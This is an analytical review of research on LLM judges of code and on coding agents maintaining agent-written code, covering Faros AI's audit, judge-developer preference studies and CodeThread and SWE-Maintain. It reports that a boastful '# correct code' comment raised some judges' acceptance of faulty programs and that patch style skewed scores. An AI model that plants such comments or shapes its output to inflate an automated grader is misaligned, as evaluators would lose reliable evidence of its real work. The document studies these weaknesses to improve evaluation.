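In *The effort halo* (2026), Faros AI, a company that sells evaluations of coding models, audits its own judge. The company therefore had a commercial reason to find a flaw it could correct. It did report a flaw, but it also reported several experiments that failed to support its first guesses about the cause.

The company's system replays a customer's past engineering work with different models. For each task, one model explores the repository and writes a weighted rubric of what a correct solution should do. A second model then scores each patch against the rubric from 0 to 1. This second model does not run the patch and is not told which system wrote it.

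For the audit, Faros AI used public benchmark tasks with working tests and looked only at failed patches. On 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, failed patches by seven models received average scores between 0.68 and 0.87. Part of that difference is fair, because a strong model's failures tend to be nearly right. Faros AI therefore compared only patches that passed none of the tests, and the differences remained. The model with the highest average on these patches, 0.86, solved only 16% of the tasks overall. A model that solved 33% scored lower, even though its failed patches looked closer to valid solutions to human readers.

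A second comparison kept the model the same and changed its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it access to the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches averaged 0.68 in a harness called Agentless and 0.47 in one called SWE-agent. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.61 and 0.40. A harness can affect which files a model reads and whether it checks its own work, so one harness may produce failures that really are closer to correct. Faros AI therefore goes too far in saying that this comparison holds capability constant and so points to style.

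The same problem weakens the comparison of patches that passed no tests. An otherwise sound patch can fail every test because it misses one condition, and so can a patch that edits the wrong part of the program. The company checked for patches with trivial faults, such as a broken import, and found that they made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The check did not cover other kinds of near miss, such as a single missed condition.

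### Comments and logging that earned nothing

Faros AI first suspected comments, because models with inflated scores wrote more of them. It took failed patches and changed only the comments, checking that the executable code stayed identical:

| Change to the failed patches | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Added neutral comments, or comments repeating the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Added professional comments saying the patch was complete and correct | +0.003 |
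| Removed the comments the model had written | −0.006 |

None of these differed reliably from zero. The middle row is most similar to Moon and colleagues' `# correct code` comment, which raised acceptance of faulty programs by up to 25 points among the four judges in the Python table.

The company next tested whether logging (lines that record what a program is doing) and error handling inflated scores. Across models, inflated scores correlated at 0.71 with logging and 0.54 with error handling, compared with 0.50 for comments. The company had a model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, and verified that the faulty logic hadn't changed. Scores fell by 0.05 on average. They also fell by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 for Go, and larger additions lowered scores more. Most of the drop came from rubric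 items about staying within the scope of the task.

Anyone who had stopped at the correlations would have concluded that logging and error handling impress the judge, when adding them made things worse.

Logging and error handling were also rare, appearing in about 3% and 10% of the failed patches, so they can hardly explain a difference found almost everywhere. Faros AI concluded that the judge responds to the overall structure of a patch, including how a model divides up the logic and which abstractions it chooses. It calls this an inference by elimination, but it ruled out only a few other explanations. It didn't reorganise a failed patch without changing its behaviour and score both versions. The difference could also arise because some failed patches were closer to correct than others. The audit's evidence is therefore least direct on layers and abstractions.

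The practical effect was also limited. Models' average scores on failed patches still put them almost in order of true ability, with a correlation of 0.94. The scores became unreliable for comparing models when they differed by less than about 0.07, or roughly ten percentage points in tasks solved. When the judge only had to pick the best of several patches for one task, the company measured no style effect beyond chance. Style would matter more in an average over many tasks, such as a leaderboard, or possibly in training.

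### Why the same kind of comment had different effects

Moon and colleagues found that one boastful comment could change many verdicts, but Faros AI found that several such comments had almost no effect. The experiments differed in at least four ways, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

The rubric seems the most likely reason. Moon and colleagues' prompt asked only whether the program was correct, and the word "correct" in a comment directly answers that question. Faros AI's judge had to check the patch against specific requirements that another model had written after exploring the repository. If one requirement is that a search must ignore capitalization, a comment praising the patch doesn't help meet it. The rubric also included items on scope, which would explain the penalty for extra code. Moon and colleagues' prompt gave judges no reason to mark down an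 unused function.

The tasks also differed. A contest submission is a complete program that a judge assesses alone, while a patch modifies an existing project, so unrelated additions to a patch are easier to recognise.

Newer judges may be better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judges estimated the probability that contest programs were correct. Edits that introduced a defect lowered that estimate by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, while harmless control edits lowered it by only 0.004 to 0.092. The judges could tell the two apart most of the time, though at least one still reacted somewhat to the harmless edits. Faros AI doesn't name the two judge models it used, so readers can't tell how much of its result is due to their being newer.

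Age can't be the whole explanation, because current models still differ widely. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The same paper reports that Tong and Zhang (2024) found a judge that was too strict on partially correct code, partly because it demanded error handling the code didn't need. Faros AI's judge lowered scores when someone added error handling, so a coding agent trying to satisfy both judges would get contradictory feedback.

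How the experimenters measured the effect may also matter. A slight change in the judge's confidence can flip a yes-or-no verdict but will barely move an average over many rubric items. But Faros AI reports that none of its padded patches crossed the score associated with solved tasks, so verdicts weren't flipping while the average stayed stable.

The next experiment would apply Moon and colleagues' six edits to the same patches and have the same judge score them with and without a rubric. Adding a seventh edit, a layer that the program actually uses, would test the explanation that Faros AI reached by elimination. The experiment would still test correctness scores, which should be the same whether a name is `calc` or `order_total`. A judge of maintainability may have good reason to prefer one of those names.

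## Where model judges and developers prefer different code

No test can show whether `calc` or `order_total` is the better name, so researchers who study judgements of code quality compare model judges' choices with developers' preferences. None of these researchers had anyone change the chosen code afterwards, so when a judge and a developer disagree, either could be the better guide to which code is easier to maintain.

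In these comparisons, whether surface signals attracted judges more than they attracted developers depended on the setting. When developers chose code for a file they were working on, many judges gave clear naming less weight than the developers did. In chat, several judges gave explanations more weight than developers did.

### How often judges pick what developers picked

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected about 500 developer choices from each of three settings. In code completion, an editor extension offered two ways to fill a gap in a file and the developer inserted one. In instructed editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two edits. In chat, the developer asked for code and picked the better of two replies.

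They gave the same pairs to 13 judges: seven general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four models trained to judge, and two reward models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the best judge in each setting, counting only pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer on a sample of 30 pairs.

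| Setting | Best judge | Judge matched developer | Annotators matched developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Instructed editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. But the annotators matched the developer on only two edits in three, so even a very good judge would score well below 100%. In chat, the gap between the best judge and the annotators is less than one pair in 30.

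The table also overstates the judges' performance because it leaves out every pair on which a judge changed its answer. Atla Selene 1 scored only 24.4% on all the chat pairs, apparently because a changed answer counted as a miss. If so, it answered consistently on about 36% of the pairs. Both reward models scored below 50% on edits. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

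Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, report much higher agreement, at 91.8% for ChatGPT 5-mini and 82.9% for Llama 4 Scout. They showed each model 146 pieces of Java code before and after a refactoring and asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain. Developers had moved lines into a new method in 84 pairs and renamed a variable in the other 62.

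These percentages don't measure agreement with human preferences. The pairs came from a dataset that Nunes, Sharma and Figueiredo describe in *MaRV*. Two reviewers judged whether each change was really an example of the named refactoring, such as renaming a variable. Nobody asked them which version was better. Amorim and colleagues kept only the pairs where both reviewers said yes, then counted a model as agreeing with humans whenever it chose the refactored version, so a judge that always chose that version would have scored 100%.

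A judge that always chose the second option would produce the same result, because the prompt always put the original first. Amorim and colleagues don't report any run with the order reversed. They repeated the prompt five times on a tenth of the pairs and got mostly the same answers, but a judge with a strong position bias would also give consistent answers.

Nor did the two models agree much on which refactorings were bad. Both chose the refactored version in 113 pairs. ChatGPT 5-mini chose it 134 times in all and Llama 4 Scout 121 times, so two judges picking at random at those rates would have coincided about 111 times. (The researchers report a kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their own counts give about 0.1.)

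The researchers' analysis of the 33 pairs where at least one model didn't choose the refactored version is more informative. They attribute 13 to missing context and eight to a bias towards neat style and naming. In the game engine Terasology, for example, the models praised a newly extracted method that exposed a constant from the graphics library to other code. If other code starts to depend on that constant, the library becomes harder to replace. But these are the researchers' interpretations, since the reviewers of the dataset recorded no reasons. The prompt also withheld the surrounding class, so the experimenters caused some of the missing context themselves.

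Agreement is weaker when models score readability on a scale. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, cites results from the CoReEval benchmark. Models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. A correlation of 0.25 means the models' scores account for about 6% of the variation in people's ratings. An older readability model, which Scalabrino and colleagues built from features of the text, did slightly better for Java, at 0.31. Human ratings are an unreliable guide to how well people understand code, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that the models' scores are worse predictors of maintenance.

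### Estimating what judges and developers value

Mittal and colleagues designed a method called TRACE to estimate what the judges and developers were responding to, which agreement rates don't measure. After collecting the judges' choices, they drew up a list of ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o proposed criteria from 90 pairs, three engineers explained which option they preferred in 30 pairs, and a model merged the results.

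GPT-5.1 then compared the two options in every pair on each criterion. It gave a score of −1 if the first option met the criterion better, 1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers also recorded 0 if GPT-5.1 changed its answer when they swapped the options. Next they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each criterion affects the chance of choosing the second option:

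$$\log\frac{P(\text{second})}{P(\text{first})} = c + \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \dots + \beta_{10} s_{10}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_{10}$ are the weights, and $c$ is a constant that accounts for any general preference for one position. One regression was fitted to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's. If a judge's weight for clarity is lower than the developers', being clearer does less to get code chosen by that judge than by the developers.

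One of their completion pairs involves a function called `stockSpan`. It takes a list of daily share prices and works out, for each day, how many days in a row up to and including that day had prices no higher than that day's. For prices of 100, 80 and 90, the answers are 1, 1 and 2. In a Python sketch, the two completions differ like this:

```python
# First completion: the loop handles every day
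def stock_span(prices):
    stack, out = [], []
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        while stack and prices[stack[-1]] <= prices[i]:
            stack.pop()
        out.append(i - stack[-1] if stack else i + 1)
        stack.append(i)
    return out

# Second completion: the first day is written out separately
def stock_span(prices):
    stack, out = [0], [1]
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
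        while stack and prices[stack[-1]] <= prices[i]:
            stack.pop()
        out.append(i - stack[-1] if stack else i + 1)
        stack.append(i)
    return out
```

The list `stack` holds the earlier days whose prices no later day has yet matched. GPT-5.1 rated the second completion clearer because it gives the answer for the first day explicitly. It rated the first completion better on "functional and logical alignment" because the loop covers every day without a special case. The developer chose the second completion. Eight judges gave the same answer regardless of the order in which the completions were shown, and five of those eight chose the first.

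The regression weights show how a judge could come to favor the first completion. Across all the completions, GPT-5's weight for clarity was 0.500 lower than the developers', and its weight for logical alignment was 0.574 higher. In this pair, clarity scores 1 and logical alignment scores −1. All else being equal, the left side of the equation is therefore 0.500 + 0.574 = 1.074 lower for GPT-5 than for the developers, so its odds of choosing the second completion are about a third of theirs. If developers chose the second completion two times out of three, GPT-5 would choose it about two times out of five.

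None of this shows which completion is easier to maintain. Writing out the first day may help a newcomer follow the logic. But in the sketch, the first version correctly returns an empty answer for an empty list of prices, while the second returns an answer for a day that doesn't exist. If the program later has to accept empty lists, somebody will have to fix the second version, which the developer preferred.

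### Less weight on clarity, more on explanation

In completions, five of the 13 judges gave clarity significantly less weight than developers did, by between 0.50 and 0.92, and none gave it significantly more. The list of criteria illustrates clarity with `user_count = len(users)`, as opposed to `uc = len(u)`, and readable names are among the most obvious surface features of code. Four judges gave logical alignment significantly more weight than developers did.

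That doesn't fit well with the idea that judges are simply easier to impress with tidy code. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things like a team's conventions, which the developer knows but which aren't available to the judge. Or developers may have glanced at two short completions and taken the one that was easier to read. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The completions in a typical pair differed by only about five lines, so most choices involved small details and had little to do with design.

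In the completion data, the researchers kept only cases where the developer took the second option, because people who take the first may not have looked at the other. That is sensible, but it means the chosen option is always in the same position. A regression with a constant could then explain every choice through the constant alone, which would make the weights meaningless. Leaving out the constant or reversing some of the pairs would solve this, but the researchers don't say whether they did either. The weights also depend on GPT-5.1's judgment of which code is clear.

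For edits, Mittal and colleagues again report that judges undervalued clarity, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity significantly less weight than developers did, while Skywork Critic gave it significantly more. Only six of the 130 comparisons for edits (13 judges on ten criteria) were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 95% level. There were 16 significant differences for completions and 13 for chat, and many of these involved the same few criteria, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

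In chat, four judges gave code explanation significantly more weight than developers did, even though their prompt told them not to let reply length influence them. Three judges gave too little weight to technical detail specific to the developer's problem. Developers apparently wanted code that suited their situation, with less commentary. The commentary may help the person who asked, but the next programmer won't see it unless somebody copies it into the project.

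### Requests for extra structure

TRACE offers only limited evidence that judges overvalue extra structure. Only Skywork Critic gave modularity significantly more weight than developers did, in both chat and edits. In completions, o3-mini and a small Gemma-based reward model overvalued a related criterion, flexibility and generality. The example for that criterion favours `load(path, fmt)`, which can handle several file formats, over `load_csv(path)`. If the project only ever reads CSV files, the general version is the kind of over-engineering that Google tells reviewers to resist in its guide.

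Three of the 13 judges tended to prefer extra structure in at least one setting, and the other ten showed no significant preference for it. Like METR's short patches, the completions and edits gave the judges little opportunity to show one.

Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, give a clearer example of a model asking for needless structure. Their system reviews code changes at Meta. One Llama model lists possible problems in a change, a second scores each problem from 0 to 10, and hand-written rules filter out the rest. Among its failures, they describe a comment about this C++ line:

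```cpp
const auto& container = getContainer(ad, adToAugment);
```

The same call appeared in three functions, and the model suggested moving it into a private helper to improve maintainability and reduce redundancy. Wong and colleagues call this nitpicking because the code is a simple three-line fetch. `getContainer` already holds the shared logic, so a programmer can change how the program finds a container by editing that one function. A helper would save work if the arguments had to change in all three places, but until then it would give every reader one more name to look up.

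The model's instructions probably explain much of this. They require it to move duplicated logic into shared functions, except for logging, and to extract any block of code that can become a separate method. By contrast, it should suggest breaking up a long function only if the function exceeds 50 lines. A model that follows these instructions will recommend helper functions whether or not they are worthwhile. The failure is therefore as much evidence about the written criteria as about the model's own preferences.

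Engineers at Meta complained most about comments on duplicated logic, documentation and using named constants. Wong and colleagues trained the second model on engineers' feedback, and its average score for duplication comments fell only from 6.58 to 6.35.

Filtering by the second model and the rules made a bigger difference. It raised the share of the system's comments that matched engineer-confirmed problems in a test set from about 13% to 78%, but the filtered system found only 1.2% of those problems. More than 5,000 engineers have access to the system, and about 60% of their feedback is positive, apparently in part because filtering removes most of the first model's comments.

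### Preferences that differ between descriptions and code

Comparing a judge's preferences with a developer's assumes that the judge has fairly stable preferences. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* tests this with 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. Each pair contrasts two solutions to the same problem on one of four axes:

| Axis | What differs within a pair | Pairs |
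|---|---|---|
| Commenting | The share of lines that are comments | 765 |
| Modularity | The number of functions and modules per line of code | 706 |
| Complexity | Running time and memory use as the input grows | 1,030 |
| Readability | A combined score from visible features of the code | 442 |

Complexity here means the computing resources code uses, not layers or tangled logic. For commenting and modularity, the researchers took snippets with few comments or no separate functions, had a small model rewrite them to add comments or functions, and checked the results by hand. The resulting pairs are closer to a controlled comparison than most pairs in TRACE. About 14% of the rewritten snippets gave different output or error messages, which the researchers attribute to random test data and minor formatting.

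Thirteen models then made two choices for each problem. In one session they chose between descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". In another they chose between the corresponding pieces of code. The researchers also reversed the order of the options and checked whether the models stuck to their choices. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Chose the same option in words and code | Kept its choice after reordering |
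|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 0% |

Two unrelated choices between two options would match about half the time. The first three models' choices matched much less often, so these models tended to choose one option when they read the description and the other when they saw the code. Qwen3 8B looked very consistent, but it kept none of its choices when the order of the options changed, because it was choosing by position.

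When both choices were in the same conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency fell to 15% and GPT-5 mini's to 21%. The scores combine all four axes and both directions of change, so they don't show whether models state a preference for modular code and then choose a single long function, or the reverse. But a model's stated preference is a poor guide to which code it will choose, so a team that asked one of these models about its preferences before using it as a judge could easily be misled.

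The researchers also had 73 software engineers rate the pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Three engineers rated each pair, and their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings drawn evenly at random. The difference was 1.81 for modularity and 1.93 for commenting. These ratings show little sign of a shared standard for how many comments to write, and only slightly more for how finely to divide the code. In a separate survey of 25 engineers, respondents agreed that such choices depend on project or company requirements.

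Agreement with developers is a difficult target for a judge. GPT-5 mini's ratings had an overall spread similar to the engineers', but on individual pairs they were 1.85 points from the engineers' average. The model roughly matched how often engineers preferred each kind of code, but it did not predict which pairs they would prefer it in. Comparing only the totals would therefore overstate how well the judge matched the engineers.

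To see why GPT-5 mini disagreed with people about complexity, meaning running time and memory use, the researchers examined 20 randomly chosen pairs where it differed from at least one engineer. Sometimes both choices were reasonable because one side judged the code on average inputs and the other on the worst possible input. In other cases the model relied on comments or readability instead of efficiency, and it sometimes chose the less efficient program because the code looked simpler. Twenty disagreements can't show how often this happens, but they include direct examples of surface signals overriding efficiency.

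## Later tasks attempted on agent-written and developer-written code

The developers and model judges in those comparisons only picked the code they preferred, and METR's maintainers only accepted or rejected code. In four experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents or human programmers had to change existing code. In two of them, coding agents attempted the same task on agent-written and developer-written code. In the third, agents worked on tidier and messier versions of the same projects. In the fourth, human programmers extended code that others had written with or without AI assistants.

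Agents did somewhat worse on agent-written code than on developer-written code. When the researchers could trace a failure to the earlier code, it was usually because that code behaved wrongly or unexpectedly, which a reader can easily miss when the code is tidy. All four experiments measured how the code affected later work, and none asked reviewers what they thought of the code.

### The same issue on two versions of the code

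In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built CodeThread, a framework on top of SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. Before the agent attempts a benchmark's issue, CodeThread empties some of the project's functions, keeping their names and parameters, and an agent rewrites them from a description. This gives two versions of the project, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. The same agent then attempts the issue on each version, and the benchmark's tests check whether it succeeded.

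The researchers kept an agent's version only if it passed every test that the developers' version passed. The agent's version also had to fail the tests for the later issue, since otherwise that issue would already be solved. With GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, just over half of the 1,377 tasks met both conditions.

Four models attempted each task once on each version of the code. The table gives the percentage of issues they resolved, with the result for the developers' code first in each pair. It covers only the tasks common to all four models. The percentages imply the number of tasks in each row.

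| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 / 66.7 | 62.6 / 61.6 | 65.7 / 62.6 | 74.7 / 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 / 50.0 | 46.9 / 50.0 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 65.6 / 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 / 38.6 | 39.0 / 39.8 | 45.2 / 32.0 | 43.6 / 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 43.8 | 62.5 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 56.2 |

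The agents did worse on agent-written code than on developer-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three, and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from professional codebases.

Every difference in the Multilingual row is a single task, as is Claude's gain on FeatBench, so the column totals are more informative. Of the 406 tasks, Claude and MiniMax each resolved 25 fewer on agent-written code than on developer-written code, GLM resolved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 resolved 187 on each. Across all four models, the resolve rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on agent-written code.

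In the full results, agents succeeded on only one version of the code in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of those it was the developers' version. Some of these differences are due to chance, because an agent that attempts the same task twice won't always get the same result. But chance alone should produce a roughly even split.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues took the 405 of these cases with complete data and fitted a logistic regression:

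$$\log\frac{P(\text{success only on developers' version})}{P(\text{success only on agent's version})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12}$$

Eight of the 12 features were static metrics comparing the two versions' cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of executable statements before and after the later task. Two features measured whether the agent had edited the same files and functions in both versions. Another recorded how often the other three models resolved the task. The last recorded whether the agent's functions handled bad input or errors differently from the developers' functions. The regression also allowed for differences between models and benchmarks.

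None of the static metrics for the inherited code predicted which version would succeed. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no effect. But the estimates are imprecise. The interval for cyclomatic complexity ranges from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

A difference in input or error handling had an odds ratio of 1.83, with an interval from 1.15 to 2.92. If the developers' version would otherwise be the successful one in 60% of cases (odds of 1.5 to 1), such a difference would raise that to about 73% (odds of about 2.7 to 1). The ease of the later task was also significant, as was how much more code the agent wrote for it on its own version, which a reviewer of the earlier code could not have seen. Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation.

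A difference in error handling can be as small as this, in the shop's code:

```python
# Developers' version: an unknown membership type causes an error
def discount_rate(customer):
    return RATES[customer.membership]

# Agent's version: an unknown membership type gets no discount
def discount_rate(customer):
    return RATES.get(customer.membership, 0)
```

Both versions return the right rate for every type listed in `RATES`, so both pass tests that use only those types. Then the shop asks for a checkout warning when a customer has an unknown membership type. The next programmer can add this to the developers' version by catching the error it raises, but the agent's version raises no error and charges the customer full price. A reviewer might well have preferred the agent's version because it looks more careful.

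The real cases are similar. In one C project, the developers' function returned zero when a call failed, so that the code using it could detect the failure. The agent's function printed the error and continued if the error message contained certain keywords. In a TypeScript project, the agent gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original didn't have. Clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box, and all nine tests for the later issue failed.

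Patel and colleagues used a language model to label these differences. A human auditor agreed with 48 of 50 labels on whether input or error handling had changed, although the auditor saw the model's answer first. The researchers then used the model to check 262 failures in which the agent's earlier functions differed in substance from the developers'. In 54 (20.6%), the difference was still there after the later task and had led to the test failure. The model classified 195 as unrelated. This explanation is well supported but covers only about a fifth of the failures, and most of the rest are still unexplained.

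It also broadens the idea of maintainability a little. The agent's `discount_rate` is as easy to edit as the developers' version, but it is less safe to build on because it hides a condition that the next programmer may need to know about. To catch that, a reviewer has to consider what the code does with input that the tests don't cover.

### Three changes in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through real changes, which are a more common way for them to end up working on their own code than rewriting existing functions. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Only the code carries over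 from one change to the next. Running the same task from two starting points separates the effect of the inherited code from the difficulty of the task. SlopCodeBench follows an agent along a single path, so a later failure there could be due to either.

Each change has tests that the agents never see. For 192 of the 300 changes, the tests came from the developers' commits, and the researchers wrote the rest from the task instructions. The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if one of those tests fails when an agent builds on its own work, the agent's code must be responsible.

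Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of results. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on developer-written code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

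Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's inherited code passed all the tests for earlier changes. The last column uses a stricter measure of success, which requires the new task to work and all the earlier tests to pass.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | Strict success on developers' / agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% / 19.6% |
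| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% / 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% / 56.6% |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 points | 54.3% / 57.0% |

In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent was building on its own code that already failed an earlier test. It almost never repaired the fault, but it hadn't been asked to and couldn't see the test. Where the inherited code passed, the disadvantage largely disappeared. In the bottom row, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code by the strict measure, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes is as good a starting point as the developers' own. The result for the new task alone is less conclusive, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6.

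A reviewer would have stopped some of the faulty code. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent's previous attempt had produced no valid change. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched parameters. But in 38%, the code ran and gave wrong results, and agents building on such code still had a solve rate on new tasks that was 4.4 percentage points lower.

In python_unidiff, a project that reads diffs, one fault led to another. The agent had to add a function that accepts a diff as text. The developers had wrapped the text in an object that a program can read like a file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to let the main constructor accept text as well. When the agent started from the developers' code, it wrapped the text and passed, but when it started from its own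 code, it reused its line-splitting and failed again. This second change was consistent with the agent's first, so a reviewer who checked whether the new code matched the code around it would have found nothing wrong.

Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble later. In parse_crontab, the agent had to make a Python 2 module run on Python 3, which has no `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` as another name for `range` throughout the module. The agent changed only the calls in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the module, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version. A maintainer could have foreseen this, much as the jsonschema maintainer objected to handling long warnings line by line. But replaying the project's history probably makes the agent's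 choice look worse than it would in a live project, where whoever wrote the later code would soon notice that `xrange` didn't exist.

Pan and colleagues also measured six properties of passing code that might make the next task harder, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the project it affected. None of them predicted the 36 cases in which an agent failed only on its own code, though with so few cases, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Simpler code was associated with the agent succeeding only on its own code, which happened in 53 cases.

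### Why the two studies disagree about code that passes

The overall losses are almost identical, at 5.5 and 5.6 points, but the results differ for agent-written code that has passed its tests. All the agent-written code in CodeThread had passed, and the agents still did worse on it. In SWE-Maintain, they did about one point worse on such code, which may be due to chance.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
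|---|---|---|
| Agent's earlier work | Rewriting existing functions | Making changes from the project's history |
| Tests of that work | The project's existing tests, which it had to pass to be included | Hidden tests for each change, used afterwards to divide the results |
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50 in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

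The tests are probably a large part of the reason. An agent's function could mishandle bad input and still pass in CodeThread, because no existing test covered that input. SWE-Maintain's hidden tests check the behaviour that each earlier change was supposed to add, so they would catch more such faults. Patel and colleagues may therefore be counting some faults as differences in error handling that Pan and colleagues count as failed tests.

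The later tasks also differ in how much they depend on the agent's work. CodeThread's later issue builds on the functions the agent rewrote, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain don't depend on the earlier changes. An agent has less to misunderstand in a small project, and CodeThread's largest loss was on professional codebases. The choice of models could matter just as much, since GPT-5 had no overall loss in CodeThread.

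Training data may also favour the developers' code. CodeThread's tasks come from public benchmarks, so a model may have seen a project's published fix during training, and that fix would suit the developers' functions better than a rewrite of them. Pan and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own projects, but answer that such an advantage should also have appeared where the inherited code passed its tests, and it didn't.

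No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Pan and colleagues nevertheless advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Keeping earlier tests passing is sound advice, but three short changes to small projects are too little evidence for relying on tests instead of review, especially if people will also have to work on the code. Their advice also assumes that the project has good tests for each earlier change, and CodeThread suggests how much a project's existing tests can miss.

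### Tidier versions of the same project

Neither experiment controlled how clean the code looked, but Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) did in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They made six pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in how many of an analyser's rules they broke. For three pairs, agents made a clean project messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and folding helper functions back into the code that called them. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project. The agents ran tests as they worked to check that behaviour stayed the same. In the pair with the largest difference, the clean version had 94 rule violations and the messy one had 2,825.

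Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. The tasks described only what the program should do and didn't name any files, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. In most tasks, it went through the parts of the code where the two versions differed most.

Cleaner code made no difference to the agent's pass rate, but the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret the drop in revisits as less uncertainty about its earlier edits. Blobs and Spaghetti Code, by contrast, had made people less accurate as well as slower, though those people were answering questions about the code rather than changing it.

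Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser that defined "clean" here. They also chose tasks to bring out a difference, so the saving on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. However, they excluded runs that were more than 50% above or below the typical figure for the same task and version, 9.7% of the total. If messy code occasionally sends an agent badly off course, that filter would understate the saving from clean code.

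This is the best evidence here that surface quality helps agents somewhat in later work. A reviewer who asks for less duplication and shorter functions may save the next agent some effort. On these tasks, though, tidier code didn't make the agent more likely to succeed.

### Human programmers who inherited the code

Patel and colleagues didn't test how people cope with agent-written code, because they would have needed to recruit too many developers. An earlier experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), did give people AI-assisted code. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants produced 76 solutions by adding a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them using AI assistants. In the second phase, 75 new participants were each randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend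 without AI, and didn't know who had written it.

| Second-phase result | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth of the finished code (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

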